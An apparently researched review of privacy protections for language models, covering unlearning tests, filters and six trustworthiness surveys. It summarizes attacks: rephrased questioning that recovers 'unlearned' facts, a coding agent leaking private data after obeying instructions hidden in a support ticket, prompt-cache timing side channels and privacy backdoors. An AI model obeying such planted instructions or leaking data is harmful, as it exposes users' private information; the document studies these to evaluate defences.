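Whether a protection appears to work depends on what is tested. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tried to remove a set of news articles from a model. One method, PINT, matched the retrained model on word-for-word reproduction while keeping 91% of the original model's usefulness. On questions about the articles, no method matched the retrained model without losing at least a third of that usefulness. A model that passes a copyright test for copied text could therefore still fail a privacy test for retained information.

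A model can also pass a leakage test because it is damaged. The researcher Shi Zenglin told 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, that one existing method left a vision-language model repeating a single word, whether the question was about somebody's home city or the hair colour in a photograph. That model would have scored extremely well on a test that counted only leaks. Shi also warned that a model that answers "I don't know" may merely have learned to refuse. Habernal mentioned in the talk that unlearning can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere, including its safety.

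### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

On 30 November 2026, Hughes (2026) presented a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, a post on Microsoft's research blog. The next day, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers had recovered forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

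*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) removed information about two authors in the TOFU benchmark, covered by 40 questions in total, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A second language model then rewrote the questions in persuasive or indirect ways and tried again after failures. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

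| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

RMU produced the headline figure and also had the lowest forget quality of the four unlearning methods. SimNPO's result is more striking because the model was nearly indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the authors, but this no longer held when the questions changed. Unlearning reduced successful recoveries by only 4% to 17% of the original rate.

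These percentages probably overstate how many facts remained in the weights. A person checked ten of the scoring model's verdicts and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the scoring model had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a recovery. A correct answer can also be a guess. The paper's main example is the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. The 87.5% gives an upper bound on the attack's success but no lower bound. Running the same attack on a model that never trained on the two authors would show how often guessing alone succeeds.

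Gupta and colleagues also asked the plain questions in seven other languages and recorded leaks in only 2.95% of cases. They detected leaks by word overlap with the reference answer, which can miss a correct answer written in another script. The rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were all zero. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that changing the language alone changed the verdict on another unlearning method. It also cautions that invented facts added by fine-tuning may not behave like real personal information from pre-training.

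Other evidence supports the main conclusion that a model can retain a fact it no longer states. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered supposedly removed facts from several kinds of unlearned model, often more easily with questions that required several steps of reasoning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts, and later ones displaced earlier ones. Facts that the model could no longer state in answer to any test question still kept about 69% of the rise in log probability that training had given them. This was ordinary forgetting rather than deliberate unlearning, but it shows why a test for erasure should check the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

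### Refusals and output filters

Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that steer the model with extra input and leave its weights unchanged. The methods' forget quality was poor for two authors and almost zero for twenty. Output filters and hidden instructions not to reveal personal details also leave the weights unchanged, because they act only on the model's input or output. The model still gives Oduya's number the same probability, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

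Training a model to refuse changes its weights mostly in ways that make a refusal more likely. The text can remain stored in the weights, which is why fine-tuning brought back much of the book text that Llama 3.1 405B had stopped producing.

These measures are still worthwhile in a hosted product, where users can't access the weights. A company can add a filter without retraining the model, and the filter also catches phone numbers that the model has just read in a document or found through a search. However, the filter has to distinguish private numbers from public ones. If it blocks every phone number, it also blocks a train company's helpline, and if it uses a list of private numbers, the company must store and protect that list.

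Because the protections act on different leaks, a developer can combine them.

| Protection | Leak it limits | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate removal | Word-for-word output of much-repeated text | Near-copies, short details, text that appears once |
| Scrubbing | Names, numbers and addresses that the software recognizes | Details it misses, and clues that identify someone indirectly |
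| Private pre-training | Traces of any one training sequence | Facts repeated in many sequences |
| Private fine-tuning | Traces of any one fine-tuning record | Everything memorized in pre-training |
| Unlearning | Answers to direct questions about chosen data | The same facts under persistent or indirect questioning |
| Refusals and filters | Private details in a hosted product's output | Everything in the weights |

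## How trustworthiness surveys treat privacy

Few of the people who have to choose among these protections will read the trials themselves. Many will turn to a trustworthiness survey, which covers privacy along with requirements such as fairness, security and truthfulness. These surveys mostly sort and summarize other researchers' papers, so they are good evidence of what the field had studied by a certain date and how it divided up the subject. Their claims about how models behave are no more reliable than the experiments they cite, and a survey can repeat errors from those experiments or add new ones.

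Some claims pass from survey to survey without experimental evidence. *On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) judged membership inference "more feasible" than extraction because extraction requires generating so many candidates. *Trustworthy Large Models in Vision* (Guo, Xu and Liu, 2023) repeated this almost word for word and cited only Fan and colleagues. Membership inference takes less computation, but that doesn't make it accurate. Fan and colleagues also mention a finding that attacks on diffusion models fall short of practical use. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubinski, 2024) found that the attacks performed drastically worse on Stable Diffusion under a fairer test. Extraction, meanwhile, had recovered about 100 of that model's training images.

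Fan and colleagues wrote that defences lag noticeably behind attacks in federated learning and split learning, two ways for several organizations to train one model without pooling their data. Guo and colleagues cited them for the much broader claim that research on privacy defences lags behind research on attacks.

Other errors start in the survey itself. In the neighbour attack, a lower loss on the original text than on its altered copies suggests that the text was in the training data, but Fan and colleagues describe the attack as looking for a substantially higher loss. An attack built from their description would label the texts most likely to be members as non-members.

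### Six surveys compared

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers nine dimensions in about 90 pages, more than any of the other five surveys compared below. Its stated literature cutoff is May 2025, though its introduction also names later models such as GPT-5 and Sora 2.

*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025; last revised April 2026) reviews attacks on large models and agents. *A survey on large language model (LLM) security and privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) covers only language models, and the survey by Du and colleagues covers only privacy.

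| Survey | Main divisions | Literature ends | Model types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bias, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, detection of AI-generated content | May 2025 | Language, multimodal, image and video models |
| Fan and colleagues | Privacy, security, fairness, responsibility | December 2023 | Language and diffusion models |
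| Guo and colleagues | Human misuse, vulnerability, inherent issues, interpretability | Late 2023 | Vision models, including image generators |
| Ma and colleagues | Six types of model, each with its own attacks and defences | April 2026 at the latest | Vision, language, vision-language and diffusion models, and agents |
| Yao and colleagues | Benefits of language models, their use in attacks, their own vulnerabilities | About the end of 2023 | Language models |
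| Du and colleagues | Training-data leakage, leaks from systems built on models, malicious use | 2025 | Language models and systems built on them |

The next table compares how the surveys treat privacy. In what Fan and colleagues call an association attack, an attacker puts a person's name into a template such as "[NAME] has symptoms of" and lets the model complete it.

| Survey | Attacks listed under privacy | Success rates and negative results | Defences |
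|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Membership inference, extraction, theft of prompts and models, private details read from pictures | No rates, but a discussion of the attacks' limits | Differential privacy, scrubbing, unlearning, changes to training, protective noise in pictures |
| Fan and colleagues | Leaks during shared training, extraction, association attacks, membership inference | No rates, one negative result | Duplicate removal, differential privacy, scrubbing, limits on queries |
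| Guo and colleagues | Extraction, membership inference | Neither | Duplicate removal, anonymization, protective noise, differential privacy, unlearning |
| Ma and colleagues | No privacy chapter | No privacy chapter | Arranged by type of attack |
| Yao and colleagues | No privacy chapter; membership inference, attribute inference and extraction appear among vulnerabilities | No rates for these attacks | Matched to attacks |
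| Du and colleagues | Membership inference, extraction, side channels, leaks from agents, profiling, social engineering | No rates, but a clear negative result for pre-training data | Differential privacy, LoRA, defences against planted instructions |

Without success rates, it is hard to tell a serious threat from a weak one. Guo and colleagues do report them for attacks they class as security problems. One such attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, succeeded 40% of the time after its designers altered 0.0001% of the training samples. Success is simple to measure there because the model either gives the label the attacker wanted or doesn't. A membership score is harder to fit into a table because it means little without a false-positive rate and a fair set of non-members, but readers need it just as much.

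### Where privacy ends and security begins

Fan and colleagues define a model as privacy-preserving if nobody has a feasible way to derive information about its training data, and as secure if it works as expected under attack. No useful model could meet this definition of privacy literally, because a model that writes good Portuguese reveals that its developer trained it on Portuguese text. Differential privacy avoids the problem by limiting what a model reveals about any one record. Fan and colleagues' definition also leaves out secrets in a prompt and traits that a model infers, since neither has to come from the training data.

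Guo and colleagues group privacy with copyright, bias and hallucination under "inherent issues", which arise without malice from the user. In their scheme, vulnerabilities involve an outside attacker. A chatbot that reveals a stranger's address when a user asks for a restaurant would be an inherent issue. Membership inference doesn't fit this category because it requires an attacker, but they list it there too.

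Yao and colleagues classify weaknesses by whether they come from the model itself. Among those that do, they include membership inference, attribute inference, extraction, bias and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They list one study of inferring personal traits from Reddit posts both as a misuse of language models and as a vulnerability in them. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the person who loses privacy wrote the posts and may never have used the model.

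Ma and colleagues' survey spreads privacy attacks across chapters on different types of model. Its abstract lists data extraction alongside jailbreaks and poisoned training data. *Reading Note*, a reader's summary of the survey, lists ten types of attack, which also include membership inference. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Amini, 2024) similarly groups leaks of personal information with jailbreaks and poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* treats membership inference and extraction as security threats.

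Membership inference can also fall outside both subjects. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen) combines it with data contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. The method is the same, but the concern is that the model's test results will be misleading.

Du and colleagues cover the widest range of privacy risks, including side-channel attacks, which rely on neither memorization nor a clever prompt. To save computation, a provider can keep its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, which makes the reply begin sooner. An attacker who sends guessed openings and times the replies can therefore learn what another user typed. Encrypted traffic can also leak information, because the size and timing of packets can reveal the length of each token,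 and attackers can use the pattern of lengths to reconstruct text. Scrubbing the training data or adding noise during training would not prevent these attacks, because the leak comes from the provider's servers and network traffic.

Whether a survey classifies an attack as a privacy risk or a security risk affects what its readers find. In the Supabase incident, a coding agent followed instructions hidden in a support ticket and leaked private data. Du and colleagues discuss this kind of attack as a privacy risk. Yang and colleagues cover it under prompt injection in their security chapter, so someone who read only their privacy chapter would not learn of it.

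The line also affects how much attention privacy appears to get. Yang and colleagues checked 15 earlier surveys and judged that ten covered security substantially and five covered privacy substantially. One of those five, Ma and colleagues' survey, has no chapter on privacy. Yang and colleagues based the classification on abstracts and dedicated sections. They warn that it may be imperfect and invite corrections.

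### Four pages on privacy

Yang and colleagues' survey covers privacy on pages 39 to 42, the least space given to any of its nine dimensions. Security gets twice as many pages. The privacy chapter covers language models, multimodal models and image generators, then limitations. It does not cover video generators, the fourth type of model in the survey.

For language models, the chapter begins with memorization, then covers membership inference on pre-training data, fine-tuning data, examples in a prompt and retrieval collections. Next it covers data extraction from GPT-2, ChatGPT and models that write code. It also describes two attacks that steal a company's hidden prompt and the settings it uses to pick tokens. These are trade secrets more than personal data, so the chapter's use of "privacy" also includes confidentiality.

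The chapter also describes privacy backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model so that it leaks more of the data later used to fine-tune it. Yang and colleagues consider the assumptions behind this attack too strong, because the attacker must be able to alter the model and know a lot about how the victim will train it. That seems too dismissive for open-weight models. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on patient notes has to trust whoever uploaded it, and standard training recipes are easy to guess.

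Differential privacy gets the most space among the defences. Yang and colleagues explain it as a guarantee that the model will hardly change if one individual's data is added or removed. Most people would want this guarantee, but developers often apply differential privacy to smaller units, such as VaultGemma's sequences of 1,024 tokens. The survey doesn't mention this difference.

The other defences include scrubbing, leaving random tokens out of the loss during training, and adding noise to the numerical representations of words. Duplicate removal is missing, although Fan and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both recommend it and Kandpal and colleagues had shown that it cut copying by a factor of 21. This is a serious omission because duplicate removal takes few resources and hardly harms the model.

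In their privacy chapter, Yang and colleagues cite a study by Patil and colleagues for a defence that removes sensitive information directly from a model's weights. They do not mention until their closing chapter, 48 pages later, that the same study found attackers could recover deleted information by querying the model several times. A reader who stopped at the privacy chapter would misunderstand what the study found.

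The part on multimodal models covers the copying of whole models, jailbreaks that make a model name the person in a photograph, and the attack on vision-language models that uses the model's confidence. It doesn't mention that such attacks may be detecting differences between sets of photographs. It says that most defences protect training data and that stopping a model from reading private details in a supplied picture remains an open problem, which is still a fair description.

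The chapter repeats the claim in the abstract of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that over a thousand training examples were extracted from "state-of-the-art diffusion models". Most of those images came from small research models, and the figure overstates the result for Stable Diffusion by a factor of ten.

The discussion of limitations is the most careful part. It covers a risk that much of the extraction literature overlooks. Even if the training data were perfectly cleaned, a chatbot could still infer personal traits over a long conversation.

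### Four statements checked

**Memorization grows with model size when the training data stays the same.** Yang and colleagues attribute this to over-parameterization, which means having more parameters than are needed to fit the data. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorized links after fewer repetitions, and Hayes and colleagues identified more members as they enlarged a model trained on a fixed dataset. But developers usually add data as they add parameters, and when Hayes and colleagues did this, membership scores showed no clear trend. Models of similar size from different developers also differ widely in how much they memorize, as the tests on *The Alchemist* showed.

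The trend is better supported than the explanation for it. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, a model had about 20 parameters for each training text of 400 tokens, which is far too few to store every text. A model can therefore keep only some texts, and repetition strongly influences which ones. Fan and colleagues gave a better account in 2023, when they reported that memorization rises with the logarithm of each of model size, the number of copies of a text and prompt length.

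Yang and colleagues write that Min-K% "determines if an LLM was trained on specific text", but for pre-training data this claim was out of date before the end of the period their survey covers. Min-K% beat the plain loss at membership inference on WikiMIA but did no better than chance on data that Wang and colleagues split fairly into members and non-members. Results on fine-tuning data are mixed.

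The papers critical of membership inference were available in time for the surveys to cite them. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, published in April 2025, cites three, including Zhang and colleagues' argument that membership inference cannot prove a model was trained on particular data. Du and colleagues give the most accurate summary in the six surveys. They report that under rigorous conditions existing attacks on pre-training data do no better than guessing, but that pooled evidence and attacks that use more computation are changing this.

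Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that membership inference is hard on foundation models. They attribute this to near-copies, which blur the line between members and non-members. Du and colleagues' explanation, that training typically uses each text only once, seems more accurate. Near-copies do cause attacks to mistake non-members for members, but removing them barely changed the results of Hayes and colleagues' attack, while training on the data a second time made members much easier to detect.

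On average, extraction reaches only a small fraction of the training data. Tests on OLMo 2 32B extracted between 0.6% and 2.6% of Wikipedia passages, depending on the definition of extraction. Yang and colleagues therefore question whether extraction is a practical threat, but a low average doesn't justify that doubt. One thousandth of a trillion-token collection is still a billion tokens, or about 750 million words. The average also hides extreme cases such as *1984*. Du and colleagues likewise call average extraction rates insufficient and ask researchers to identify the texts most at risk.

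In the same passage, Yang and colleagues write that extraction largely avoids the problem of ambiguous membership. This claim also needs qualifying, because the retraining experiments showed that extraction does not establish which copy of a text the developer used.

Guo and colleagues say that differential privacy can greatly increase training costs and make models less useful. Yang and colleagues report significant performance losses only for fine-tuning, but the two studies they cite used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The claim holds for pre-training, where VaultGemma performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

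The tests on GPT-J suggest that a company could probably accept the tradeoff when fine-tuning a model to write in a house style, but not when fine-tuning it to learn the contents of 20,000 internal documents.

### Memorization and hallucination

Unlike specialized reviews, trustworthiness surveys could show how one requirement affects another. Yang and colleagues present this as their main contribution and credit only two of the 15 earlier surveys with covering such links. Their closing chapter discusses six combinations of dimensions, and privacy appears in one of them, with security.

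That discussion is sound but limited. It starts from the right under European law to have personal data deleted and considers how a developer could comply. Unlearning may leave the information recoverable, and jailbreaks can get around refusals. Later evidence, including the tests in which fine-tuning brought back book text that Llama 3.1 405B had stopped producing, supports both points.

The survey also links memorization to hallucination, a connection its closing chapter leaves out. In the chapter on hallucination, Yang and colleagues cite McKenna and colleagues for the claim that memorization of training data is the primary cause of hallucinations. Three pages earlier, Yang and colleagues list eight sources of hallucination, from mislabelled data to randomness in choosing tokens, but they omit memorization and don't explain why. The closest entry is overtraining on certain kinds of text.

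McKenna and colleagues' claim makes most sense for questions about a document the user supplies. For example, a user might paste in a lease with a 45-day notice period and ask how much notice to give. A model trained on thousands of leases with a 30-day period may answer 30 because it relies on memorized text instead of the lease provided. Less memorization could reduce this kind of error.

When the user supplies no document, however, memorization can prevent hallucination. A model that has never memorized Maren Oduya's phone number can refuse to answer or make up a number, as Koala 13B did with email addresses. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning, which limits memorization, lowered the share of supported claims in articles about new topics. Memorization therefore causes some hallucinations and prevents others, so "primary cause" is too strong as a general claim.

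### Invented facts about real people

Privacy chapters cover true information that a model reveals, while hallucination chapters cover false statements of any kind. A false statement about a real person is relevant to both but can easily be left out of both. Yang and colleagues define factual fabrication as output that appears factual but that no known evidence can verify, but their privacy chapter does not consider invented personal data. Fan and colleagues' definition of privacy excludes such data because an invented fact is not information about the training data.

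In Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, an extraction test would miss the invented murder conviction, and a hallucination test would count it as one false claim, the same as a wrong date. Neither test measures the harm, because it was the true details about his home town and children that tied the accusation to him. A better test would ask a model about real people who have agreed to take part, and record how often it makes a damaging false claim about someone readers could identify.

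### Unequal exposure

Surveys usually discuss fairness in terms of stereotypes and unequal accuracy, but leakage can be unequal too. Yang and colleagues include a relevant finding in their chapter on detecting AI-generated text. Detectors based on perplexity wrongly flag essays by non-native English speakers more often than those by native speakers, perhaps because the non-native essays have lower perplexity.

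The plain loss attack relies on the same measurement, since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and it labels low-loss texts as members. With one cutoff for everyone, it should therefore wrongly label texts by non-native speakers as members more often. It should also miss more members written in minority languages, which tend to have higher perplexity. These are predictions that researchers could check by reporting false-positive rates for each group. LiRA should be less affected, because it compares each text's loss with its loss in models that never trained on it.

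There is some direct evidence that exposure varies between people. Hayes and colleagues found that texts with unusual words are easier to detect, which could put people with rare names or rare diseases at more risk. Du and colleagues report that vision-language models tend to guess well-known landmarks and places that are common in their training data when inferring locations. People who live in much-photographed cities may be easier to find, and strangers looking for someone else may be sent to them by mistake.

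Protections may also be uneven across groups. A scrubbing program that recognizes "Smith" as a name more reliably than "Oduya" would leave more of Oduya's records in the data. In DP-SGD, clipping shrinks the longest gradients most, and these often come from examples the model predicts badly, so the model could lose more accuracy on a dialect rare in the training data than on a common one. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training suppresses new facts, which gives some support to this idea, but they measured facts, not groups of speakers.

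### Remedies that work against each other

Huang and colleagues conclude from their TrustGen tests that improving one dimension often affects others, and they give exaggerated safety measures as an example of the downside. Yang and colleagues write that security can conflict with fairness because adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand manipulated inputs, can lower its performance for some demographic groups. They cite a study in which hate-speech detectors misjudged African American English, but it supports the claim only weakly because they don't connect those detectors to adversarial training.

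Their own chapters contain better examples involving privacy. They recommend retrieval to reduce hallucination, but their privacy chapter cites two studies of membership inference against retrieval systems, and Du and colleagues describe several ways to extract the documents themselves. A clinic that adds patient notes to its assistant to make the answers more accurate also gives attackers a new way to try to obtain those notes.

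Another remedy for hallucination is to train more heavily on reliable sources. Yang and colleagues cite Meta, which gives extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia. Extra weight can mean repeating the same text during training, and repetition is one of the best-established causes of memorization. For Wikipedia, the harm to privacy is probably small because the text is already prominent. The harm would be greater if a developer gave extra weight to court records or medical case reports because they were reliable.

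Efforts to make models easier to check can also conflict with privacy. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Du and colleagues report that more reasoning can make an agent's final answer more cautious about private information, but the longer reasoning text creates more opportunities for that information to appear. An assistant scheduling an appointment might leave a patient's diagnosis out of the message but mention it in the reasoning. Similarly, giving users token probabilities can help them judge a model's confidence, but most membership attacks also need those probabilities.

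Watermarks can threaten privacy even when a model has memorized nothing about its users. Yang and colleagues describe SAEMARK, a method that embeds a signature for each user in generated text so that a detector can recognize it later. This could help a company trace someone who produces fraudulent messages, but it could also let anyone with the keys identify a person who used the same model to write an anonymous complaint about an employer.
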